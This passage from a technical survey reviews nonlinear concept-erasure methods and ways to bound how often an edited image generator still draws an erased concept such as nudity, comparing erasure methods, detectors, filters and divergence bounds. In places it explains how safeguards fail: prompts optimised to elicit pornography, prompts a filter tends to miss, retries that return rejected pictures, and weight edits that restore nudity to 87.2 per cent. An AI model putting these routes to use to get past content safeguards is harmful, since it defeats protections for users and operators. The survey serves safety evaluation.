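2. Train a projection of the features against a linear classifier that tries to recover the concept, as RLACE does with the embeddings themselves.
3. Train a small neural network that turns each original embedding into a new one whose features match the projected features.

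They applied it to gender in GloVe word embeddings. Before the erasure, classifiers with every kernel were more than 99 per cent accurate. The erasure mostly worked against a classifier with the same kernel and settings, whose average accuracy fell to 59 per cent for polynomial kernels and 69 per cent for Gaussian ones. But a polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98 per cent. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97 per cent whichever kernel they had used for the erasure. Changing the kernel or its settings changes the list of features, and removing gender from one list need not remove it from another.

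The nonlinear versions also did no better than the linear one on a test of whether male names are closer than female names to the names of scientific rather than artistic fields. The score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one. Some effects of a concept may therefore depend mainly on information that a linear eraser already removes.

### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try to remove every kind of dependence instead of the part visible to one kernel. Their measure of dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For n examples it is

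HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K_h C K_Z C)

where K_h holds the similarity of every pair of embeddings, K_Z holds the similarity of every pair of labels, and C subtracts averages. With the dot product as the similarity, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the numbers in the embedding and the label, so a value of zero means linear guardedness. With a Gaussian kernel, it also takes in covariances between nonlinear functions of the embedding and the label. It is then zero, over the whole distribution, only if the embedding and the concept are independent.

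Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. Train a small neural network, the encoder, to produce new embeddings with a low HSIC with the concept and a high HSIC with the original embeddings and the encoder's own input. If labels for a useful task are available, the encoder also keeps its HSIC with those high.
2. Look for smooth functions of the encoder's output that have zero covariance with the concept and are as strongly related as possible to the information worth keeping. The values of these functions become the input for the next round.

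The repetition is important because when the researchers trained a single encoder, even one with four hidden layers, it stopped improving before it had fully erased the concept.

Obliviator was tested on text embeddings with gender or race as the concept to erase, using the best score from a set of nonlinear attackers. On embeddings from BERT models fine-tuned for each task, the best earlier method left attackers 12 to 14 points above the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. Obliviator brought them close to the accuracy of guessing.

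How much other information erasure removes depends on how strongly that information is related to the concept. Akbari and colleagues tested this on tweets labelled as happy or sad and as written in African-American or Standard American English, using dialect as a proxy for race. They varied the share of happy tweets in African-American English, gave the sad tweets the opposite mix, and erased race until attackers could predict it with only 55 per cent accuracy.

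| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The loss from erasure was close to zero when sentiment and race were unrelated, and more than 14 points when they were strongly related. The researchers attribute this to the skewed sample, which biases the estimate of HSIC. But some loss is unavoidable whenever the two are related. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a mechanic. If an embedding is independent of gender, any classifier that uses only the embedding must predict "nurse" at the same rate for women and men. Its error rates for the two genders therefore add up to at least 60 per cent. With equal numbers of women and men, its accuracy can't exceed 70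 per cent.

### A failed attack may be a badly trained one

Akbari and colleagues also found that a nonlinear probe can fail to detect a concept that is still present. After erasure with the single four-layer encoder, neural networks trained to recover gender did no better than chance, which would normally count as success. But a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel recovered gender from the same embeddings with about 80 per cent accuracy. When the researchers compressed the embeddings with the second step of their method, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The networks had failed earlier because they were hard to train.

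They therefore report the highest score from ten attackers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines). They also check whether a five-layer network can fit its own training examples. By the end of erasure, its accuracy even on these examples was close to chance, which is stronger evidence that the two groups overlap than failure on new examples alone would be.

A frozen denoiser makes this problem worse because it already computes many nonlinear functions, and one of them might detect a trace of the erased concept that would be hard for a new probe to learn.

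Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem. Their optimisation is numerical and may not reach independence.

### The October 2026 method and its guarantee

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective. An encoder turns the embedding h into r(h), and a decoder d tries to rebuild h from r(h) and the concept label. The training loss is

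average of ‖h − d(r(h), Z)‖² + λ HSIC(r(h), Z)

where λ sets the strength of the erasure. Because the decoder receives the label separately, r(h) doesn't need to contain it. The first term encourages the encoder to keep everything else, and the second penalises any dependence on the concept.

The theory concerns the ideal case. If r(h) is independent of Z, the information it keeps about the original embedding is

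I(h; r(h)) = H(h | Z) − H(h | r(h), Z)

where H is entropy. If the decoder also rebuilds h perfectly, nothing about h remains uncertain once r(h) and Z are known, so the last term is zero. The erased embedding then keeps as much information as any independent embedding can.

This theorem assumes independence and does not prove that training achieves it. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees describe embeddings that meet the ideal conditions, which a finite training run may not reach. For imperfect reconstruction, they also prove a bound on how much of the other content is lost, but it doesn't limit how much of the concept remains.

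The new method nevertheless did better than Obliviator in experiments. On BERT embeddings of biographies, profession accuracy was about 80 per cent before erasure. Erasure lowered gender accuracy to about 56 per cent, close to the 53.7 per cent expected from always guessing "man". At that level, profession accuracy was about 74 per cent with the new method and about 56 per cent with Obliviator, or 61 per cent when Obliviator had profession labels to train on. These figures come from the best of five training runs.

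A small dependence remained, which Simai and colleagues tested for on new data, using 20 separate samples of each size. On one of the two sets of tweets, they detected no dependence between the erased embeddings and race in any sample of 1,000, but they detected some in 13 of the 20 samples of 5,000. On the same set, where the two groups are almost equally common, a neural-network probe reached 52.9 per cent accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3 per cent. By the formula above, 57.3 per cent accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.15. If a generator used embeddings with this much dependence, the bound would allow draw rates 15 points apart.

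### What perfect erasure can keep

The ceiling H(h | Z) also appears in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), which examines when an eraser can reach it. The analysis assumes that there are finitely many possible embeddings and that the groups share none of them. The method also requires knowing how common each embedding is.

Under these assumptions, an eraser could easily make the embeddings independent by giving every prompt the same one, but keeping other information is harder. The paper gives an exact method for groups that have the same list of probabilities, ignoring order. It matches each embedding in one group with an equally common embedding in the other, then gives both the same erased embedding.

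The nurses and mechanics meet this condition, and they show what the method can do to a prompt's meaning:

| Prompt | Share of prompts | Share within gender | Erased embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| a woman working as a nurse | 40% | 80% | A |
| a man working as a nurse | 10% | 20% | B |
| a woman working as a mechanic | 10% | 20% | B |
| a man working as a mechanic | 40% | 80% | A |

A appears in 80 per cent of the prompts for each gender, so the erased embedding is independent of gender. It also keeps 0.72 bits of information, the maximum possible here. But half of the prompts with embedding A are about nurses and half are about mechanics, and the same is true of B, so the profession is lost completely. The only information left is whether the profession is typical of the person's gender.

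The same example satisfies both conditions of Simai and colleagues' theorem, because a decoder given A and "woman" can correctly rebuild the female nurse. Given A and "man", it produces a male mechanic. Their theory assumes that everything apart from the concept is independent of it. Here, whether a profession is typical of the person's gender meets that condition, but the profession itself doesn't. The theorem doesn't require a more sensible mapping than this one, although a trained encoder may well learn one.

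When the two lists of probabilities differ, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses a random mapping that still makes the embeddings independent of the concept but preserves less information than the theoretical maximum. The exact guarantee also requires knowing the true probabilities. The method erased the concept perfectly in tests on artificial data with three numbers per embedding. For real text embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee no longer held exactly.

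### Is general nonlinear erasure feasible?

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect a concept from every nonlinear classifier while keeping the rest of the embedding intact, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. It reasons that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and that an embedding could contain the concept in encrypted form. Without the key, an eraser can't tell which parts of the embedding to change, and deleting everything would also destroy the useful content.

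This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that text encoders produce anything like it. It also matters less for image generation than for privacy, because a denoiser without the key couldn't use an encrypted concept either. Full independence is therefore a stronger condition than image generation needs. The two groups have equal draw rates whenever the function g, the share of seeds that produce the concept, has the same average in both. An eraser fitted to g would work for only one generator and one detector, but *LEACE* suggests that methods designed for a particular model may be the better direction if its general approach disappoints.

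### Applying these methods to an image generator

None of these papers reports a test on an image generator. Their experiments used word and text embeddings, artificial data and, in Simai and colleagues' case, language models that generate text.

One obstacle is that Obliviator outputs a new and often much shorter list of numbers, which a frozen denoiser can't take as input. Simai and colleagues' decoder could solve this by rebuilding every prompt's embedding from r(h) and the label for "concept absent". The result would have the original format and depend on the prompt only through r(h), so it would be independent of the concept if r(h) is.

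In text generation, however, this full replacement failed. When Simai and colleagues applied it at every word in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the concept did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. They switched to an edit that keeps the original activation and adds only the change that the decoder makes:

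h′ = h + β [d(r(h), absent) − d(r(h), present)]

At β = 1 this equals d(r(h), absent) plus the reconstruction error h − d(r(h), present). That error can still contain the concept, so the edit doesn't preserve independence. The edit did lower the text's average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074 at β = 1 and 0.018 at β = 3, but perplexity rose to 3.81 and 6.86. Full replacement might do less harm in an image generator with cross-attention, because the generator encodes the prompt once and reuses the result at every step.

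The length of the prompt embedding is another obstacle. An eraser would have to make the whole sequence of tokens independent of the concept, because two tokens that carry no information about it individually can still reveal it together. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 77 tokens with 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers per prompt, while the longest embeddings in the Obliviator tests had 4,096. Detecting a remaining dependence in a space that large could take far more than the thousands of examples that Simai and colleagues used.

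### The draw rate and new prompts

Even perfect protection against nonlinear classifiers would not limit the draw rate, because independence makes the two groups' rates equal but not necessarily low. With a total variation distance of 0.02, the two groups could have draw rates of 1 and 3 per cent or of 91 and 93 per cent. To bound the rate, someone would also have to measure it for one of the groups.

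Like linear guardedness, independence holds only for the mix of prompts used to fit the eraser. In the table above, it depends on most of the women being nurses and most of the men being mechanics. Suppose users start asking for mechanics in 80 per cent of prompts about each gender. Most prompts about women then have the erased embedding B and most prompts about men have A, so a classifier can guess the gender correctly 80 per cent of the time. The total variation distance has risen from 0 to 0.6, although the eraser hasn't changed. Someone searching for a prompt that brings the concept back can move even further from the original mix.

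## What would bound how often the concept is drawn?

The most direct way to bound how often the concept is drawn is to generate many pictures and count how many show it. The other options are to filter the finished pictures, or to prove that the generator behaves almost like one that lacks the concept.

### Counting pictures

Suppose that the draw rate is ρ and that we generate n pictures, each with a new prompt drawn from P and a new seed. The chance that none of them shows the concept is

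(1 − ρ)ⁿ

If the draw rate ρ is 0.2 per cent, the chance of finding no picture of the concept among n = 1,500 is about 5 per cent. If we find none, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the draw rate is at most 0.2 per cent, because any higher rate would have produced at least one more than 95 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, finding none among n pictures gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/n.

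When there are hits, the usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval. It contains every rate at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of hits and the probability of getting at most that number are both at least 2.5 per cent. Because the interval also sets a lower limit, its upper limit is slightly higher than a one-sided limit at the same confidence level. For no hits in 1,500, it is 0.25 per cent. The interval is valid for any sample size and assumes nothing about the embedding or the denoiser.

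Bounding the rate of a rare event by counting takes many samples. An upper bound of one in a million, for example, requires about three million pictures, none of them showing the concept. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the lower bound stays at zero until the first occurrence, which can take a very large sample when the output is rare.

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, counted nudity in this way for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four erasure methods. Two of the methods, UCE and RECE, edit the weights directly. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the denoiser, while Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights alone and steers each denoising step away from unsafe content. For each model, Zhu generated 1,500 pictures from four explicit prompts, such as "a naked woman", and flagged nudity with NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts.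 A second detector, which classifies the whole image, scored the same pictures for most of the models. Another test used 931 prompts from the sexual category of I2P, a benchmark whose prompts don't ask for nudity explicitly.

| Model | Explicit prompts, NudeNet | 95% interval | Explicit prompts, second detector | I2P prompts, NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 88.2% | 86.5–89.8% | 44.3% | 19.7% |
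| SLD | 85.5% | 83.7–87.3% | 43.1% | 14.1% |
| UCE | 16.4% | 14.6–18.4% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 8.3–11.4% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| RECE | 1.4% | 0.9–2.1% | – | 1.4% |

Zhu counted an erased object as present whenever its class was among an image classifier's five best guesses. After UCE, churches still appeared in 85.9 per cent of pictures, golf balls in about 81, garbage trucks in 76.7, gas pumps in about 26 and parachutes in 21.4. After RECE, churches appeared in 7.0 per cent, garbage trucks and parachutes in 1.3 per cent each, and golf balls in none of 1,500 pictures. With SLD, churches, garbage trucks and parachutes stayed above 97 per cent.

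These rates for UCE are far higher than the average of 7.8 per cent that Zhang and colleagues found over ten objects. Zhu's generous counting rule may explain part of the gap, and different edit settings may explain the rest. A draw rate for UCE therefore means little without the exact model and counting rule.

### One generator has many draw rates

A count of flagged pictures applies only to the prompts used to generate them. With SLD, 85.5 per cent of pictures from explicit prompts were flagged, compared with 14.1 per cent from I2P, so a test on I2P alone would have made the method look much safer than it is. The intervals for explicit prompts cover an equal mix of four prompts, and more seeds can't make up for having so few prompts.

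Newer generators vary as much. *InGuard* (2026) measured how often five of them produced risky pictures. For risky prompts, the rate ranged from 21.6 to 94.0 per cent, depending on the model and the type of risk, while no category of harmless prompts exceeded 3.2 per cent. One version of FLUX.2 produced pornography 52.8 per cent of the time on a set of prompts that researchers had optimised against older Stable Diffusion models, 30.5 per cent on the paper's own set, and less than 26 per cent on most other sets.

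The number of pictures each user sees also matters. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) generates ten pictures for each of 4,703 prompts and reports both the share of unsafe pictures and the share of prompts with at least one. If every prompt had a draw rate of 1 per cent, 9.6 per cent of prompts would give at least one hit in ten pictures. Pictures from the same prompt also tend to have the same result, so treating all 47,030 as independent would make the interval too narrow for predicting results on new prompts.

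Models can also retain images that never appear even in a very large sample. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) added extra images to the training data of diffusion models in varying numbers of copies. Images with fewer than about eight copies never appeared in 100,000 samples, but another measurement showed that the models had memorised some of them. Such an image hardly matters to someone who only uses the generator, but it could matter to someone who can steer the denoising or change the weights.

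### When the detector is wrong

The interval is correct for flagged pictures, but to find out how often a person would see the concept, we need the detector's error rates. Suppose that it flags a share d of the pictures that show the concept and a share f of those that don't. The flag rate is then q = ρd + (1 − ρ)f, which gives

ρ = (q − f)/(d − f)

Zhu applied this correction with d between 90 and 98 per cent and f between 1 and 5 per cent. It changed UCE's rate from 16.4 per cent to between 12.3 and 17.3 per cent, and RECE's from 1.4 per cent to between 0 and 0.45 per cent. All of RECE's flagged pictures could therefore be false alarms, even though the interval for the share flagged excludes zero.

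Misses weaken an upper bound less, provided we know how common they are. False alarms can only raise the flag rate q, so if the detector finds a fraction d of cases, the true rate ρ is at most q/d. With no flags in 1,500 pictures and a detector that finds 90 per cent of cases, allowing for misses raises the bound from 0.20 to 0.22 per cent.

But d is hard to estimate. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that a nudity detector missed 11.9 per cent of cases even on generated pictures with simple targets. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety checkers with human labels on 400 generated images and found agreement on 59.0, 73.5 and 89.2 per cent of them. An edited generator may also draw distorted or partial bodies that a detector misses more often than ordinary ones. We would have to measure d on the edited model's own pictures of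 the concept, which are scarce if the edit works.

The choice of threshold has similar effects. Zhu counted NudeNet scores above 0.5, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower thresholds give many false alarms. It also warns that a low flag rate doesn't show that the pictures still fit their prompts.

Detectors agree more on how the erasure methods rank than on the share of pictures that show the concept. Zhu's second detector flagged half as many pictures from the unedited model as NudeNet did, but it put the methods in the same order. In another comparison, NudeNet flagged between 0.8 and 18 per cent of the samples and a detector based on CLIP flagged between 29 and 99 per cent, but the order was again the same. On I2P, however, the second detector put ESD slightly ahead of RECE.

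### Filtering the finished pictures

A filter checks each picture and withholds those in which it finds the concept. Suppose that the generator has a draw rate of 10 per cent, and that the filter misses 5 per cent of the pictures with the concept and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the others. Of 1,000 pictures, 100 show the concept and the filter lets 5 of them through. It also releases 882 of the other 900. The concept therefore appears in 5 of 887 released pictures, or 0.56 per cent. With m for the share missed and f for the share wrongly rejected, the general formula is

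released rate = ρm / [ρm + (1 − ρ)(1 − f)]

The share of released pictures that show the concept depends heavily on how often the generator draws it. With the same filter, a draw rate of 88 per cent leaves the concept in 27 per cent of released pictures, while a draw rate of 1.4 per cent leaves it in 0.07 per cent. So a filter works much better after an eraser has made the concept rare, if the remaining pictures of the concept are no harder to detect.

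The figures are less alarming as a share of requests. If the service returns nothing when the filter rejects a picture, a fraction ρm of requests return the concept. That fraction can't exceed m, which is 5 per cent here, even if the generator draws the concept every time. A bound on the filter's miss rate therefore also limits how often a request returns the concept.

We can also certify the miss rate, m, by counting. If a filter misses none of 300 pictures of the concept, m is at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses such bounds to choose instructions for a language model that screens inputs for attacks. When it compares N candidates, it divides the allowed chance of error by N, because the best of many results may be due to luck. With 20 candidates, no misses in 300 would give a bound of 2 per cent instead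 of 1.

This covers any mix of prompts for which the miss rate still holds. An attacker will look for prompts whose pictures the filter tends to miss, and m can then be much higher than in the test. (If the filter and the count use the same detector and threshold, the released rate is exactly zero, but only because the filter's mistakes no longer count.)

Retries can also undo the guarantee. In Lee, Yoon and Kang's *SPOT* (2026), a language model rewrites a risky prompt, the unmodified generator draws a picture, and a second model checks it. If the check fails, the procedure starts again, but after a set number of failures it returns the last picture anyway. Lee and colleagues don't count such pictures as certified. If the generator with a draw rate of 88 per cent gets three attempts at an unchanged prompt, all three fail the check for 59 per cent of requests, and about 70 per cent of all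 returned pictures show the concept. Rewriting the prompt should reduce that share by lowering the draw rate, but the filter's guarantee holds only if the service refuses to return a rejected picture.

### Staying close to a model that lacks the concept

A different kind of bound compares the generator with a reference model that rarely draws the concept. If the reference model draws it at rate ρ₀, and the total variation distance between the two models' distributions of pictures is t, then ρ is at most ρ₀ + t. The same inequality bounds the gap between two groups of prompts after approximate erasure, but here it compares two generators given the same prompts.

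The original generator is the wrong reference for bounding how often the concept is drawn. Lee and colleagues prove that lowering the average risk score from u to τ requires a total variation distance of at least u − τ from the original. For Zhu's explicit prompts, going from 88.2 to 1.4 per cent requires an average distance of at least 0.868. An eraser can stay close to the original on unrelated prompts, but its output must differ greatly on prompts that ask for the concept.

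It doesn't help much to require a distance from the concept instead. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, look for the generator closest to the original whose divergence from a model of the unwanted concept is at least some value b. But a generator can be far from that model and still draw the concept often. Suppose that the concept model produces other pictures only once in 10 billion draws. A generator that shows the concept in half its pictures then has a divergence of at least 10.8 nats from the concept model, because the other half would be so improbable there. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

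Another of their constraints comes closer to bounding how often the concept is drawn. It requires the generator's pictures to have an average probability density of at most ε under the concept model. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε/c of the pictures can have a density above c. This limits how often the generator draws typical pictures of the concept, but unusual ones can have a low density, and the limit doesn't cover those.

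### Bounding the divergence step by step

To show that two generators are close, we can compare their denoisers. Suppose that both start from the same distribution of noise and that at each step t both add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₜ. Let Δₜ be the difference between the average next grids that they would compute from the same current grid. The divergence between their whole sequences of grids is

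D = Σₜ E‖Δₜ‖² / (2σₜ²)

where the average runs over sequences from the edited generator. Each term is the divergence between two Gaussian distributions with different means and the same spread, and the chain rule for divergences adds the terms up.

Girsanov's theorem gives the continuous-time version, which *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) uses to turn errors in a denoiser into errors in its samples:

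D = ½ ∫ σ(t)² E‖s(x, t) − s₀(x, t)‖² dt

Here s and s₀ are the two models' scores, their noise estimates rescaled by a known factor. In effect, D adds up the squared difference between the scores over the whole generation process.

Discarding information can't increase a divergence. The finished pictures are only the last element of each sequence, so their divergence is at most D. A detector's verdict discards even more, which leaves a comparison of two probabilities:

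ρ ln(ρ/ρ₀) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ₀)) ≤ D

We can solve this numerically for the largest ρ that satisfies it. Pinsker's inequality is simpler and gives ρ ≤ ρ₀ + √(D/2). For a reference rate of 0.1 per cent, the two compare as follows:

| Divergence D | Largest draw rate by Pinsker | Largest draw rate by the binary bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 2.3% | 0.27% |
| 0.02 nats | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 nats | 50% | 13% |
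| 5 nats | no limit | 80% |

Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit on the change in probability for every event. The binary bound is tighter because it also uses the reference model's low probability of drawing the concept. When that probability is 0.001, even the binary bound places no limit on how often the generator draws the concept once the divergence exceeds 6.9 nats (−ln 0.001).

A divergence of 0.02 nats is a very strict requirement. If it is spread evenly over 50 steps, each Δₜ can have a length of only 0.028σₜ. The latent grid in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, so the noise added at a step has a typical length of 128σₜ, and the two denoisers would have to agree to within about 1/4,500 of that length. Guidance makes this requirement harder to meet. If the models agree on the empty prompt, a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies their difference at a given grid by 7.5, and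 so its contribution to D by 56.

The formula also needs fresh noise at every step. Many practical samplers are deterministic after the initial noise, including the one Zhu used to measure draw rates. These samplers have σₜ = 0, so any difference between the denoisers makes D infinite, and the formula gives no bound even if the pictures are nearly the same.

Two generators can have a large D and still draw the same pictures with the same frequency, because part of the score difference moves probability around without changing how often any grid occurs. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) separates out this part and proves a tighter bound that uses only the rest. In the paper's experiments on images, the part with no effect made up most of the remaining error by the end of training. But the paper's method for measuring the other part can underestimate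 it, so the measurement can't be used to guarantee a bound.

The ideal reference would be the true distribution of pictures without the concept, but nobody can compute its scores exactly. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (2022) shows that a comparison with an ideal process also needs terms for the size of the sampling steps. A more practical reference is the edited generator itself with an empty prompt. Premkumar uses the squared difference between the scores with and without a label to measure the mutual information between label and image. The same calculation for one target prompt would bound how much more often the concept appears with that prompt than with an empty one.

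All these bounds still need a value for ρ₀. Showing by counting that ρ₀ is at most 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 pictures without a hit, and the same count on the edited generator would bound ρ directly. The comparison is therefore useful mainly if one well-studied reference model can be used for many edited versions. The comparison covers the prompts for which someone has measured both D and ρ₀.

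### Near access-freeness

A stricter condition limits how much more probable any single output can be. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call a generator k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, no output is more than 2ᵏ times as probable as under a "safe" model trained without that work. If we add up the probabilities of all pictures in the concept event, we get

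ρ ≤ 2ᵏρ₀

If the reference rate is 0.1 per cent, the concept can be drawn at most 0.2 per cent of the time with one bit and 0.8 per cent with three. With ten bits the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it no longer limits the rate.

Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a generator. They split the training data so that each work appears in only one half, train a model on each half, and give every output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose each model reproduces its own memorised work half the time and both otherwise draw from the same distribution. In this example k is at most 1 bit, and the combined generator never draws either memorised work, because each has probability zero under one of the models.

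This works for a single painting but not for a concept like nudity, which would appear in both halves of the data. Both models would draw it, and so would the combination. Vyas and colleagues consider one work at a time, since copyright doesn't protect a style. For a concept, the safe model would have to train on data with no examples of it. Even then, the model might sometimes draw it, as the explicit images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggest.

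Their image experiment shows how far the bound is from being useful for concepts. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, with many copies of two other pictures added. They rejected any output whose whole denoising sequence was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as probable under the full model as under either of the half-data models. This removed 3.5 per cent of the outputs, and none of 2,000 samples from the resulting generator was a copy of either picture.

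The guarantee was k < 501 bits, which allows an event to be up to 2⁵⁰¹ times as likely as under a safe model. A safe model is estimated to produce any particular picture with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so exact copies remain practically impossible even after multiplying by that factor. For a concept event with a reference rate of 0.1 per cent, or about 2⁻¹⁰, the same factor gives no bound. Counting samples gives a tighter bound here, since finding no recognisable copies in 2,000 samples bounds their rate at 0.15 per cent.

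The condition covers every prompt, but only one output at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a user who sends many prompts can reconstruct the training data from a near access-free model, however small k is, because each answer may leak a little more. Cohen proposes comparing everything a user produces with what the same user would have produced with a model trained without the work. Differentially private training limits the influence of any one training example. It satisfies Cohen's condition if at most one example derives from each protected work, but common concepts don't meet that requirement either.

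Near access-freeness also applies to a model's outputs, not its weights. Vyas and colleagues point out that their generator may contain a full description of its training data. If someone with the model files skipped the rejection step or ran one of the underlying models alone, the guarantee would no longer apply.

### The least-action barrier

Zhu's audit asks how hard someone would have to push a generator to make it draw the concept every time. The push is a vector added to the denoiser's computation at each step, and its cost is the divergence D between the pushed and unpushed processes. The lowest cost that makes the concept certain is called the least-action barrier, and in theory it equals

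B = −ln ρ

where ρ is the draw rate of the unpushed generator. The binary bound shows that no push can cost less. The pushed generator has a draw rate of 1, so the left side of the inequality reduces to −ln ρ. To see that this cost is enough, keep only the denoising sequences that end in a picture of the concept. Each becomes 1/ρ times as probable as before, so the divergence from the original is ln(1/ρ). A draw rate of 1 per cent corresponds to a barrier of 4.6 nats, and 0.1 per cent to 6.9.

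If we could compute the barrier exactly, we would know the draw rate for that prompt and detector. Zhu instead estimates it by searching numerically for a small push that makes two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, recognise the concept. For nudity, the estimates were 3.9 nats for UCE, 75.5 for ESD and 224.5 for RECE. These rank the three methods correctly but are too high, since the measured draw rates of 16.4, 9.8 and 1.4 per cent correspond to 1.8, 2.3 and 4.3 nats. A barrier of 224.5 nats would mean a draw rate of about 10⁻⁹⁷, yet NudeNet flagged about 21 of RECE's 1,500 pictures.

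One reason is that the search may find a push much larger than the smallest one that works. For churches after RECE, the estimate fell from 240 to 146 nats when the search ran for 150 rounds instead of 60. Repeated searches differed by 8 to 38 nats. The search also uses a deterministic sampler, for which the link between a push's size and its probability doesn't strictly hold. Zhu therefore makes claims only about rankings.

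Even without the last problem, the estimate would err in the wrong direction for a guarantee, which needs an upper limit on the draw rate. Any push that works gives an upper limit on the barrier, and so only a lower limit on the draw rate. A low estimate of the barrier shows that the concept is easy to reach, but a high estimate doesn't show that it is hard to reach, because the search may have missed a smaller push.

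The barrier estimates ranked the models well. Zhu compared them with counted draw rates for 18 erased models, covering nudity and five kinds of object, using different detectors for the two measurements. The rank correlation was −0.76, so models with higher barriers tended to draw the concept less. In all 18 comparisons of two methods on the same concept, the method with the higher barrier had the lower draw rate.

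Eleven of those comparisons include SLD, which has a barrier close to zero and draws the concepts almost as often as the unedited model. Only seven compare two methods that edit the weights. A much simpler measure, the distance between the edited and original weights, ordered 18 of 19 pairs correctly, though the barrier has the advantage of requiring only the edited model. Comparisons between concepts are less reliable. After UCE, the barrier for gas pumps was 286 nats, higher than the barrier for nudity after RECE, but gas pumps still appeared in 26 per cent of pictures.

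The same search may eventually help estimate the probability of events too rare to count. We can generate pictures with the push, which makes the concept common, and then weight each picture by how probable its denoising sequence would have been without the push. In a two-dimensional test problem, Zhu used this method to estimate a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. Zhu hasn't yet shown that the method gives correct probabilities for a full image generator.

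### When users can change the model

A count, a measured divergence and a barrier each apply to one fixed set of weights and one sampling procedure. If a user deletes the filter, the released rate returns to the generator's own draw rate. If a user edits the weights, the old figures no longer apply, and a new count is needed even if the edit was meant to remove the concept.

Zhu's attempts to repair erased models changed the rate greatly in both directions. A further edit of the UCE model, based on pictures and pushes that had brought nudity back, lowered its draw rate from 16.2 per cent to zero in 1,500 new pictures. Zhu chose the edit using one set of seeds and measured the rate on another, so the selection didn't bias the result. But a similar edit, aimed at an embedding computed to restore nudity, raised the rate to 87.2 per cent.

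For churches after RECE, the repair lowered the rate at which the model drew them from 7.1 to 2.1 per cent. Applying the erasure formula to the word itself a second time raised it to 28.5 per cent. All of these edits were meant to erase the concept, but someone who wants it back can keep whichever edit raises the rate most, and no bound measured on the released model limits the rate after that edit.
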